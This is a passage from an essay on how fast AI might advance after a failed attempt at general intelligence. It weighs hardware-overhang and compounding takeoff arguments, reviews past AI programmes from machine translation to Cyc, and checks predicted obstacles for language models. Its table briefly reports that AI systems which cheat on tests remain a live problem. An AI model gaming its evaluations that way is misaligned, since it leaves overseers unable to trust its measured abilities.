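Byrnes argues that a gradual rise would require something that lets the new approach do impressive work but keeps it below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of effort, and he cannot think what that would be. Limited computing power seems a reasonable candidate. According to Genewein and colleagues, the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so a 30- to 300-fold increase would take two and a half to four years if the first version already filled the largest data centres. If it ran on a few graphics cards, a company could supply the increase in an afternoon. A lot therefore depends on how much computing the new approach needs at first, and Byrnes guesses that amount from what he thinks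 the brain computes. The human brain is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that people will perfect it within two years of noticing it.

### Ten years of spare hardware

A long wait for the missing idea could make the jump larger. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines a hardware overhang as a situation where enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists when somebody develops the software.

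Suppose a laboratory fails in 2028 because it lacks one idea, and finds the idea in 2038. Suppose also that, with the idea, a human-level system would have cost $1 million a year to run on 2028 hardware, so an annual budget of $1 billion would have paid for 1,000 copies. If computing per dollar keeps growing 1.5-fold a year, as it has for six decades, it will be about 58 times as high by 2038 (1.5¹⁰), and the same budget will pay for about 58,000 copies as soon as the software works, even if the AI cannot improve itself.

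*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from the common argument that cheap human-level hardware would lead to human-level AI within a couple of decades, then considers what follows if software is the limit. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), gives reasons to think software might be the limit. Computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and about 20 times as many people worked in computer science, but the intelligence of AI had not grown nearly as much. Some discoveries have to come one after another, so 10,000 people working for a year probably can't do what 1,000 people do in ten years.

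They concluded from this that if the software is easy, the first human-level AI will arrive when it only just fits on the largest computers. There will be no spare hardware for more copies, and progress will at first be only about as fast as progress in hardware. If the software is hard, AI will arrive late, when there is a large overhang of spare hardware, and a rapid and sharp intelligence explosion becomes possible. Sandberg thought it was hard to argue coherently for an AI transition that was both late and smooth. So evidence that AGI is harder than people hoped should lead us to expect it later, but with a larger jump when it arrives.

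Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, expected the first AI to run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed, according to *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011). For computers to become that much faster than necessary, attempts at AI would have to keep failing for quite a long time. If computer speed grows 1.5-fold a year, an increase of three orders of magnitude takes 17 years.

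But a failure of software may also stop hardware progress. This happens in Vinge's "Age of Failed Dreams" and in Yudkowsky's fizzle, where faster chips accomplish so little that Intel has no reason to build new factories. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, thought that Moore's law could continue for many more decades, but only if there was demand for more computing. The table shows how much depends on whether hardware keeps improving.

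| Hardware during a ten-year software failure | Copies for the same money, compared with the start |
|---|---|
| Computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year throughout | 58 times as many |
| It grows 1.5-fold a year for five years, then stops | 8 times as many |
| It grows 1.2-fold a year throughout | 6 times as many |
| It stops growing at once | The same number |

The reply is strong if the failed systems are useless, because then nobody wants more chips, but much weaker if they are useful but not general. In the plateau world, companies keep buying chips to run cheap copies of existing systems, which unintentionally builds the overhang. Byrnes expects that by then there will be enough chips to run hundreds of millions of human-level systems. Those chips would already be in use, but a company whose new system did the work of a good engineer could presumably outbid one using them to process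 insurance claims.

The first working version may also be very inefficient, which is a more serious problem for the example. If it needs 1,000 times as much computing power as the mature version, the 58-fold gain isn't enough to make up the difference, and nobody can run a large number of copies until researchers have made the software more efficient.

An overhang could shorten a stall without causing a jump. In his 2026 essay *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepts that language models may stall but expects little delay. ChatGPT came about five years after the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and companies spent most of that time scaling up. They now have the computing power to scale up a new paradigm almost at once. Alexander expects a few months of confusion while laboratories try out proposals they already have. Progress would then resume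 where language models stopped, at about the same rate as before.

He estimates the wait with Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted for a time a will last at least a further time t with probability a/(a + t). Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the rule gives a median wait of nine more years for an equally important idea, and a 25% chance that it comes within three. For an advance as large as deep learning itself, which is 16 years old by his count, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it comes within about five. This is a reasonable answer to people who take "we need a new paradigm" to mean "not in our lifetime". But it is a weak forecast, because it depends on which past ideas count as paradigms, and nothing guarantees that the next one leads to AGI.

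### Slightly worse versions come first

Alexander's smooth recovery is already close to the compounding view, whose usual starting point is I. J. Good's argument of 1965. As Yudkowsky quotes it, the argument has three steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and there would be an intelligence explosion.

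Good concluded that "the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that man need ever make". He called the explosion unquestionable, but the third step needs another premise, which the philosopher David Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If each increase always yields a smaller one, the series can die out, as a chain reaction does in a pile with k below 1.

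A failed attempt hasn't produced Good's machine, so his argument doesn't directly apply to it. The compounding view extends the second step of his argument to parts of the work. Designing an AI system involves writing code, running tests, choosing settings and reading other people's papers, and a system well short of AGI can do some of these tasks. In Alexander's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, early systems such as Codex, OpenAI's programming model, speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and systems near the human level do most of it. The early stages then take slightly less time than people expect, and the late ones take much less.

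In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives the main reason to expect such intermediate systems. He argues that, for technology in general, it is usually easier to work out how to make a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself. If many people are trying, somebody will build the slightly worse version first. A system slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still transform the world, with economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great.

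On this argument, most failed attempts at AGI would produce a slightly worse version of AGI. A laboratory that tries to build a system able to replace all its engineers, and gets one that replaces a third of them, has missed its goal but still has something very valuable to sell. Its competitors can see that too, so money and computing would flow into AI years before anybody succeeded, and developers would make the easy improvements along the way rather than leave them for one lucky group to find later.

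Christiano turned this into a prediction about the world economy, which Alexander explains in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows a little under 3% a year. Christiano expects it to double over a complete four-year period, growing about 19% a year, before it first doubles in a single year. He calls this a slow takeoff, but the name is misleading because AI has a larger effect on the world sooner if the weaker systems are already useful.

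Christiano claims that slightly worse versions of a technology come earlier and that they are nearly as valuable. The first claim is quite hard to deny, but the second needs its own evidence, because a small technical difference can make a large difference in value. An engineer could easily build a nuclear pile with k = 0.999 before one with k = 1.001, but the earlier pile couldn't sustain a chain reaction on its own.

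### Whether nearly there is nearly as useful

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued over a similar question in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts that later became a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Neither expected stagnation. Hanson has predicted that once machines can do human work, the world economy will take between a month and a year to double. They disagreed about how the economy would reach that rate of growth.

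Yudkowsky attributes something like the combustion case to Hanson, though he notes that Hanson hasn't confirmed the description. In this case, a single AI system is small compared with an economy of seven billion people. The first systems are expensive and do a small part of the world's thinking. As they get cheaper, they do more of it, and growth gradually speeds up. Most improvements to AI come from the wider economy. Yudkowsky, by contrast, thought that one project's system could improve in ways that led to further improvements, and that the project could then leave everyone else behind.

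Much of this depends on how useful a system is just before it reaches the goal. Hanson thinks a system that can do 95% of a job is worth a lot, because a company can hire people for the other 5%. In Yudkowsky's view, the missing 5% may be what lets a system improve itself, and without it the system's abilities don't grow rapidly.

Both views can be right about the same system. Suppose a project takes a person 100 days, and an AI system does some of the work in almost no time. If it does 90 days' worth, the project takes ten days, which is ten times as fast. If it does 99 days' worth, the project is 100 times as fast. If it does all of the work, only the AI's speed limits the project. So a system that falls just short of full automation is very valuable, as Christiano says, and automating the last bit of work can increase speed more than all the earlier automation did.

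This assumes that people can supply the missing part. They often can if it is a separate task, such as choosing which experiment to run, but it is harder if every step requires the missing ability. Someone who cannot remember yesterday's results won't become a good researcher with an hour of a colleague's help each afternoon. An AI system that cannot learn an unfamiliar job over several weeks might have a similar defect, and then 99% of the ability could provide much less than 99% of the value.

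Byrnes's description of language models supports Christiano here. He compares them to people who can do narrow parts of building a company but need angels to step in, assign tasks and keep the project on track. Human managers can do the angels' job, and companies pay for systems that work this way. Byrnes would reply that this applies to language models but not to their successor, which he expects to be useless until shortly before it is superhuman.

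Garfinkel (2020), in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities*, separates the claim that AGI will emerge suddenly from the claim that its aftermath will be explosive, which people often treat as one. Byrnes's argument requires sudden emergence but not self-improvement afterwards. Christiano rejects sudden emergence but still expects extremely fast growth eventually. Someone who thinks failed attempts will lead to steadily better systems can therefore still expect an intelligence explosion, but not one that arrives without warning.

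### The years before success

Christiano and Yudkowsky resumed the dispute in an online conversation in September 2021. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano's side as expecting investment and capabilities to ramp up continuously. Proponents of the delayed-jump view expect much less to happen before the jump. An observer could check several of these differences between a failed attempt and an eventual success.

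| What to look at | Delayed-jump view | Compounding view |
|---|---|---|
| The best systems after the failure | Flat, or better only at the kinds of thing they already do well | Better at more and more kinds of work, including AI research |
| Income from systems short of AGI | Large or small, with little effect on the breakthrough | Growing, and paying for the next attempt |
| The approach that finally succeeds | Obscure until shortly before | Already a leading product, or an addition to one |
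| The world economy | Much like today's | Doubles within four years before it ever doubles within one |
| Warning time | Two years at most in Byrnes's version | Several years |

The collapse and plateau views also predict a flat frontier. Ten flat years after a failure would therefore be strong evidence against the compounding view, but would not help much to distinguish the delayed-jump view from the plateau view, because progress would look almost the same under both until the jump.

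Rapid improvement would be easier to interpret than stagnation, but still somewhat ambiguous. If AI systems took over a growing share of AI research and each new system arrived sooner than the last, it would be hard to argue that failed attempts change little. Byrnes could still say that the improving systems were like chess engines on a larger scale. Testing this would require checking whether they were gaining the abilities he says they will always lack, such as running a large project for months without help.

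The delayed-jump view also suggests looking at small, obscure fields. Byrnes compares the future approach, as it will appear shortly before it succeeds, to probabilistic programming today, which leads on a few benchmarks, has some niche commercial uses and a few enthusiasts, and otherwise gets little attention. Many fields fit that description, and nearly all of them will remain obscure.

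## How earlier attempts at general intelligence ended

Several large programmes have aimed at general intelligence, or at a task that seemed to need it, and all fell short. The table lists six of them. The sums are not adjusted for inflation, and some are rough.

| Programme | Aim | Years and money | Where it stalled | What funders did next | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation (US) | Good English from Russian scientific papers, with no human help | About 1954–1966; $12–20 million | Words whose meaning depends on the subject | The US government stayed away for some 20 years | Work in linguistics, tools for translators, a few systems |
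| General problem solvers (US and UK) | One program for problems of every kind | Late 1950s to 1973; no reliable total | Combinatorial explosion | Britain cut back for almost ten years; the US military wanted practical results | Programming languages, methods of search |
| Expert systems (mostly US) | A specialist's judgement, written as rules | About 1980 to the early 1990s; over $1 billion a year by 1985 | Brittleness and the cost of upkeep | Most buyers left after 1987 | Rules inside ordinary business software |
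| Fifth Generation (Japan) | Parallel computers that reason, converse and translate | 1982–1992; about $400 million | Ordinary computers caught up, and the software had few uses | The ministry started another ten-year programme with other methods | Free software, trained researchers |
| Strategic Computing Initiative (US) | Machines that see, hear, speak and think like people | 1983–1993; $1 billion | The parts never became one system | DARPA cut AI deeply from 1987 | Military planning software, early driverless vehicles |
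| Cyc (US) | Common sense, entered by hand | From 1984; about $200 million | It never learned enough by itself | Work went on, paid for by contracts | A company and a very large knowledge base |

Funders cut back sharply in four of the six cases, which seems to support the collapse view. It is less clear why they cut back, or how much research slowed as a result.

### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

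On 7 January 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM showed the press a computer that translated Russian into English. They had chosen in advance the 49 sentences it translated, and it had a vocabulary of 250 words. Newspapers covered the demonstration enthusiastically, and the US government funded machine translation research for the next decade.

Some researchers came to think that good machine translation requires understanding the text, though nobody had meant it as an attempt at AGI. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to work on machine translation full-time, gave a famous example in 1960. A boy has been looking for his toy box, and then we read "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that this pen is an enclosure for small children, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A dictionary lists both meanings and grammar allows both, so a program would need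 to know how big things are. Bar-Hillel thought it hopeless to give a machine an encyclopedia of such facts, and concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was impossible.

In 1964 the funders set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) prints four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system wrote "onion/bow" for a Russian word that can mean either, and another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The committee said the sentences from 1954 were easier to read than these, and called the early results "deceptively encouraging".

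It had three main reasons for doubting that the work was worth paying for:

- **Quality.** In a test with physics texts, people who read raw machine output were 21% slower than readers of a human translation and scored 29% lower on comprehension. When somebody had corrected the output first, the gaps were still 11% and 13%.
- **Cost.** The Air Force's corrected machine translations cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, and outside translators charged $33.
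- **Need.** One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

Only the first of these is purely a failure of the technology. The committee said it might have taken a different attitude if there had been a pressing need for machine translation. A bad system is in a much weaker position in a market full of cheap, underemployed translators than in one where human labor is expensive.

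The committee put government spending at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, thinks US research on machine translation received closer to $12–13 million, because the $20 million also covered conferences, a British project, the committee's own costs and, probably, a good deal of computer equipment.

Pierce did not want research on computers and language to end. He recommended $2.5–3 million a year for computational linguistics, more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year, even by the committee's own count. Others had asked him for this statement because they feared that people who read only the report would cut all such research. The committee also favored further study of machine translation for the sake of science, though not in the hope of useful translations any time soon. But according to Hutchins, the public and other scientists concluded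 that machine translation was hopeless, and for years an interest in it was almost shameful. Drew McDermott made a similar assumption in his worst case at the 1984 panel, that funders treat sound and unsound projects alike.

Some research continued, though. In *Science*, Nelson (1967) reported projects still running at the University of Texas, Georgetown and the CIA. Hutchins notes that Wayne State University continued until 1972 and Texas until 1975, and that the German company Siemens paid to restart the Texas project in 1978. One of the four systems that produced the poor passages about guinea pigs was probably a precursor of SYSTRAN, which the US Air Force adopted in 1970 and the European Commission bought a few years later. Its users were content with rough translations that a person could correct.

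Some of the by-products were more useful than the translations. The German armed forces had a computer that printed a glossary of the technical terms in a text, in the order they occurred. Translators without the glossary took 66% longer on average, and those who had it made a third fewer errors. ALPAC also credited the work with a large effect on linguistics, because parsing ordinary sentences by computer had shown how many were ambiguous. Hutchins doubts that linguists would still agree.

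Good machine translation eventually came from other methods. From about 1990, researchers at IBM and elsewhere had computers learn from large collections of existing translations, and neural networks later did this much better. Bar-Hillel was right that the methods of 1960 would not produce good translation, but he mistakenly ruled out all others, and these succeeded without anyone having to write his encyclopedia.

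### General problem solvers and the Lighthill report

The General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Clifford Shaw began in 1957, had a more obviously general aim. It compared the present state of a problem with the goal and looked for an action that would reduce the difference. If it could not yet take that action, it set a new goal of making the action possible. Newell and Simon illustrated this with a father who has to take his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery, so the next goal is to get one from a repair shop.

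The method worked on puzzles and simple proofs in logic. In 1960 Simon expected machines to be able to replace people in every function of an organisation in much less than 25 years, as the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in *Communications of the ACM*.

The trouble was the number of possibilities. If a program has b choices at each step and looks d steps ahead, it faces bᵈ sequences. In chess, b is about 35, so four moves ahead means 1.5 million sequences and eight moves ahead means more than two trillion. Turned round, the formula gives the depth that a program can reach if it has time to examine N sequences:

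d = log N / log b

A computer 1,000 times as fast can therefore search only about two moves further (log 1,000 / log 35 ≈ 1.9). This is the combinatorial explosion, which has the same logarithmic form as Vinge's joke about software and hardware. A program can escape it only with knowledge of which possibilities to ignore, and in the 1960s people had to supply that knowledge.

Britain's Science Research Council asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician with no background in AI, to review the field. His survey opens the *Lighthill Report* by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues (1973), which also contains replies from four other researchers. Lighthill divided AI into three parts. Category A was advanced automation, such as reading printed characters, and Category C was the use of computers to model the brain. Category B, which he called "building robots", was meant to connect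 the two and included most work on general intelligence.

He found respectable progress in automation and brain modelling, though less than researchers had hoped for, and very little in the work that was supposed to connect them. Programs did well when their authors had put in a lot of detailed knowledge about one subject. General problem-solving programs had always been disappointing, and the goal of a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever". Meanwhile, respected scientists were writing to him that an all-purpose intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

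Lighthill tried to look 25 years ahead, so we can compare his view with what had happened by 1997:

- He reported a general opinion that highly general systems with a large store of knowledge, able to learn or organise themselves, were an unrealistic hope for the 20th century. This was correct.
- He wrote that the recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach". By the late 1990s, American banks were using a neural network that read millions of cheques a day.
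- He called the money spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". In 1997 anybody could buy a program that took dictation at a normal speaking pace.
- The best chess programs of his day played like good club amateurs. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, mostly by the method that Lighthill had described, a very fast search guided by human knowledge of chess.

He was right to be pessimistic about general intelligence but much too pessimistic about some narrower uses. A funder who believed him on both would have saved money on general intelligence but missed a lot of useful work on those narrower uses.

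Lighthill's critics replied at the time. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, argued that the B in Lighthill's scheme should stand for basic research, because the practical work and the brain models could hardly flourish without it. John McCarthy of Stanford pointed out in his *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and named many authors without citing any specific paper.

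There is also some doubt about how far the report caused the cuts. Haigh writes that the council commissioned it specifically to justify taking money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in Britain. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him beforehand, and the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) calls the steer quite strong. Agar adds that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems. The council could probably have found a distinguished scientist to recommend keeping the Edinburgh laboratory if it had wanted to.

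Whatever the motive, the effect in Britain was real. By 1979 the Department of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh had only four academic staff, according to Williams (2024). Japan's Fifth Generation project prompted a recovery, and in 1983 the British government started the Alvey programme, with £350 million for advanced computing, including AI. The computer scientist Roger Needham had largely agreed with Lighthill in 1973, but Agar records that in October 1982 he and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities. AI had improved in those nine years, but fear of Japan seems to have done more to change the politics.

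### Knowledge by hand

The general methods failed, but a more specialized approach worked. Lighthill had singled out DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of a molecule from measurements of its fragments. It succeeded because its developers had studied the chemistry in great detail. Expert systems made this approach a standard method. To build one, an engineer interviewed a specialist and wrote down what the specialist knew as several hundred or several thousand if–then rules, which the computer then chained together.

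Expert systems were a very good business for about ten years. The program that configured computers for DEC saved the company an estimated $40 million over six years, and other companies copied it. But each rule covered only the situations that somebody had thought of. Douglas Lenat, an AI researcher, gave the example of a program for diagnosing skin diseases that was given a description of a rusty old car and diagnosed measles. Engineers call this brittleness. When a case falls outside its rules, an expert system has no common sense to fall back on, as a human specialist would, and does not detect that the rules no longer apply.

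The rules were also expensive to maintain. DEC kept bringing out new products, so somebody had to keep rewriting the rules, and changing one rule could break others. The systems could not learn from their mistakes. In 1987 the roughly half-billion-dollar market for computers built specially for AI programs collapsed when ordinary workstations became as fast and much cheaper.

Japan's Fifth Generation project ran into the same competition. Its engineers built working parallel computers designed for logical inference, but by 1992 ordinary processors had improved so much that few companies wanted the machines. The project also produced little of the conversation, translation and vision it had advertised. The Japanese ministry that funded it gave the software away and responded to the failure by changing the method, starting a new ten-year programme, Real World Computing, that put more weight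 on neural networks.

The Strategic Computing Initiative was the American response to Japan. By 1985 it had 92 projects at 60 institutions, and it planned to combine their results into machines with something like human intelligence. The separate parts often made progress, but nobody managed to combine them. In 1987 Jack Schwarz took over the DARPA office in charge and cut the AI work severely, because he did not think AI was the next wave of technology. Yet DART, a planning program that came out of the initiative, was so useful for moving supplies in the Gulf War of 1991 that DARPA said it had more than repaid 30 years of spending on AI. The driverless vehicle that DARPA had abandoned also laid some of the groundwork for later ones. These benefits were large, but they came from narrow applications and did not bring general intelligence noticeably closer.

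Lenat thought the answer to brittleness was to write down common sense. He began Cyc in 1984, after his earlier program Eurisko had run out of useful discoveries. His staff entered facts such as that people who die stay dead and that a glass of water has to be carried upright. He expected that once Cyc had enough facts, it could learn the rest by reading ordinary text, with people answering its questions. His plan therefore had a threshold, much like Fermi's pile, above which the facts would multiply without people entering each one.

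Lenat first guessed that Cyc would need about 250,000 rules. In a long 2025 obituary of the project, Yuxi Liu counts 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. Cyc never reached the threshold. It may have been only a little further on, as Lenat continued to believe, but the number of rules had grown to more than a hundred times his first estimate, which suggests that the estimate had little basis. Language models have since learned a great deal of common sense from ordinary text, without the hand-written foundation that Lenat thought they would need.

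### Climbing trees to reach the moon

Most of these programmes began with an impressive demonstration, and their supporters expected more work of the same kind to bring similar progress. Bar-Hillel and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. Climbing a tree brings a person a few metres nearer to the moon, and climbing a taller one gives a better result that the climber can measure and publish, but no tree is tall enough to reach the moon.

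The fallacy is to assume a continuous path from the first success to the goal. The 1954 translations worked because the organisers had chosen the sentences, and the method did worse as the text became more varied. Something similar happened with Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, which could discuss a table of coloured blocks in fluent English and persuaded many researchers around 1971 that general AI was in sight after all. Lighthill admired it greatly, but he noted that a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks. He correctly expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat any attempt to extend the method to a much wider subject.

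If a method works less well, or needs far more resources, as its subject widens, then its early success is weak evidence that it will reach its goal. This rough test would have raised doubts about SHRDLU, expert systems and the first machine translation programs. It is less useful for deciding that a method will never work, because the resources needed to widen the subject can change for reasons outside the method.

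### Neural networks, twice written off

A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and it learns the strength, or weight, of each connection from examples. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built an early version, the perceptron, with money from the US Navy. He hoped that its successors would learn to make decisions and translate languages. The simplest perceptron has a single layer of weights. With two inputs, x and y, and weights a and b, it outputs 1 if ax + by is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise.

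In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on what such machines cannot do. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the right answer is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1:

- When both inputs are 0, the answer must be 0, so t cannot be negative.
- When only x is 1, the answer must be 1, so a is greater than t. In the same way, b is greater than t.
- Then a + b is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the machine also answers 1 when both inputs are 1. That is wrong, and no choice of weights avoids it.

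A second layer solves the problem. One unit detects whether at least one input is on, another detects whether both are on, and a third outputs 1 when the first unit is on and the second is off. People knew this in 1969, but they did not know how to train a network with several layers, and Minsky and Papert suspected that extra layers would not help much. Funding for neural networks was hard to find through the 1970s.

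The missing idea was backpropagation, which works backwards from an error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. Several people found versions of it, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. Interest in neural networks returned, but by the late 1990s most researchers preferred other methods, which had a neater theory and often worked better on the small datasets then available. Neural networks fell out of favour for a second time, even though banks were using one to read cheques.

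They came back for good in 2012, in a yearly competition to recognise objects in photographs. The best error rate had gone from 28% to 26% the year before. A network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton then brought it down to about 16%. The network had several layers and learned by backpropagation, so its central ideas were at least 26 years old. Two other things had changed in between:

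- **Data.** The network learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. In 1986 there was no web to collect them from, and no cheap way to pay thousands of people to label them.
- **Computing.** The team trained it in under a week on two graphics cards made for video games. At growth of 1.5-fold a year, a dollar bought about 38,000 times as much computing in 2012 as in 1986.

There were also several smaller improvements in how to train such networks, which mattered a fair amount.

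This is the best historical case for the delayed-jump view, but it fits only partly. Progress was sudden in 2012, and few people outside a small group expected it. But for most of the wait, the idea already existed and researchers lacked the hardware and data to make it work, which is the reverse of a hardware overhang. And cheque readers, which used a slightly worse version of the technology, were making money more than ten years earlier, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

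The case is also evidence against Vinge's loop, in which AI's failure ends demand for faster chips. AI disappointed people several times between 1969 and 2012, but chips kept improving because buyers wanted them for spreadsheets and games. This may be less reassuring now, since AI has become a major reason to buy the most advanced chips.

Among the approaches that had failed by 1975, neural networks would have seemed unlikely to succeed later. Expert systems looked more promising in 1985 but led to little. It is hard to find evidence from the time that would have let anyone reliably predict which of the two would succeed.

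### Whether there was a winter in the 1970s

Neural networks survived partly because there were still people around to work on them. Most accounts describe 1974–1980 as a first AI winter, which began with Lighthill. Haigh disputes this. He looked up the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), and found:

- 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969
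- 3,500 members by the middle of 1978, or growth of about 23% a year through what people usually call the worst of the winter
- one in every eleven members of the ACM in the group by then, while the ACM as a whole had grown by less than 50% since 1969

Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977, and the phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books.

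Haigh attributes the familiar story to a few elite laboratories. ARPA, as DARPA was called until the early 1970s, had funded most of the AI research at MIT and Stanford with few conditions. Then Congress, worried about military influence on universities during the Vietnam War, required ARPA's spending to be directly relevant to defence. The researchers who lost this funding later gave the lectures and wrote the memoirs behind the familiar story. Elsewhere, a growing number of universities were hiring people to teach and study AI.

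Membership of a society measures interest and is weak evidence of funding or results. A student who pays a small fee for a newsletter counts as much as Minsky, and Haigh presents the figures as only a first step. Britain did have something like a winter, as the staff numbers at Edinburgh suggest. But interest in AI was growing, so the 1970s don't qualify as an AI winter for the field as a whole. The collapse view therefore loses one of its two main examples.

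He does accept the other one. In *Communications of the ACM* he describes a government-funded bubble in the 1980s whose end began "the real AI winter", a slump of two decades. The slump had some benefits. According to the magazine's summary of his column on those years, a loss of faith in the dominant approaches "created space for new ideas". During the slump, researchers did most of the work that made the success of 2012 possible, so the field did not stagnate technically, even though it was a long winter for funders and the public.

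### What six cases can support

The six cases in the table are too few to support a general rule, such as that funders usually leave after a failure. Funders cut back sharply in four of the six. If we treat the six as a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 22% to 96%.

These cases are not independent, so there may be only three or four separate failures. Japan's project prompted the American and British programmes of the 1980s. Expert systems were the main technology behind all three, and DARPA was a major funder of several of the American efforts. Historians also remember these programmes because they failed publicly, whereas character recognition, once considered AI, gradually became an ordinary product and is not counted among the attempts.

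Earlier attempts also had small budgets. The Strategic Computing Initiative cost $1 billion over ten years, and a single large AI data centre now costs many times that, even after adjusting for inflation. Small programmes with one or two government funders are easy to cancel. An attempt that failed with hundreds of millions of paying users might end quite differently, for better or worse, and there is no earlier case like it.

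I would put more weight on the technical pattern than on the financial one.

The methods that stalled in these cases mostly depended on people to supply the knowledge, while the one that recovered learned from data and improved with more computing. This pattern comes from only a handful of cases, but there is at least a mechanism behind it, since computing has become cheaper every year and human labour has not.

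The historical record is least informative about the compounding view. Failed AI programmes did leave useful tools for later researchers, above all programming languages, which Lighthill thought invaluable well beyond AI. But neither SHRDLU nor DEC's configuration program could help design its successor. Almost none of the earlier systems could do any part of AI research, so we cannot infer from their failures how fast the next attempt would go if the failed system could help with the research.

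## Whether recent systems stalled on the obstacles predicted for them

Language models are the current attempt at general intelligence, and critics have for years predicted obstacles that would stall them. If the critics were right, the best models should have stopped improving when laboratories reached those obstacles. The table lists six of the obstacles, with the date of an early, clear prediction of each.

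| Obstacle | Predicted in | How people measure it | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortage of training text | 2022 | Text used in training against the total stock | Worked around, with extra computing |
| Diminishing returns to larger pretraining runs | 2022 | Prediction error against computing used | Still there, but worked around |
| Unfamiliar puzzles | 2019 | ARC-AGI | Mostly overcome, though the latest result depends on the software around the model |
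| Long tasks | 2023 | Time horizons | Much reduced, but high reliability is far off |
| Continual learning | 1989 | No accepted test | Still there, partly worked around |
| Systems that cheat on tests | 2016 | Audits and incident reports | Still there |

### Running out of text

Laboratories first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. Larger models need more text, and people write a limited amount. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at the research organisation Epoch AI expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, based on an estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text.

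The true stock could easily be three times as large, but if training sets grow threefold a year, that would push the date back by only one year.

Genewein and colleagues agree that models are growing faster than the supply of new text. Laboratories have responded by using models to produce training data. The simplest way of doing this fails, because models that repeatedly train on their own raw output stop improving and can get worse. It works better if the output gets better before the next model trains on it:

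1. A model makes many attempts at a problem, or spends a long time on one.
2. A checker picks out the good answers. For a computer program this can be a set of tests, and for a proof it can be software that verifies each step.
3. The laboratory trains the next model on these answers, so that it can find similar ones with less effort.
4. The new model moves on to harder problems.

AlphaZero became superhuman at Go in a similar way. The method replaces scarce text with computing, which laboratories can buy. But it needs a reliable way to check answers, and nobody has one for legal advice or business plans. The shortage of text may therefore still hold back some abilities, though it has not stopped progress overall.

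### Larger models, smaller gains

Returns to pretraining have always diminished. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that a model's prediction error, L, falls very slowly with the computing used to train it, C:

L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times as much computing reduces the error by about 11%, and a hundred times as much by about 21%. Laboratories kept paying for more computing because these small reductions brought useful new abilities. Gary Marcus doubted that this would last and argued in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022) that larger networks would not become reliable at reasoning.

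By the end of 2024, some of the people who had built the models were also saying that this kind of scaling was nearly over. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that December that pretraining as people knew it would end because there is only one internet. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model yet. Many users found it only modestly better than earlier models, and OpenAI withdrew it from its service for developers within five months.

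Progress at the frontier continued because laboratories had found other uses for computing power. They trained models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and let them reason for longer before replying. The critics were right about pretraining, but wrong if they expected progress to stop with it. Marcus had also recommended combining neural networks with conventional symbolic programs. That part of his advice has held up quite well, since today's systems write and run code as they work.

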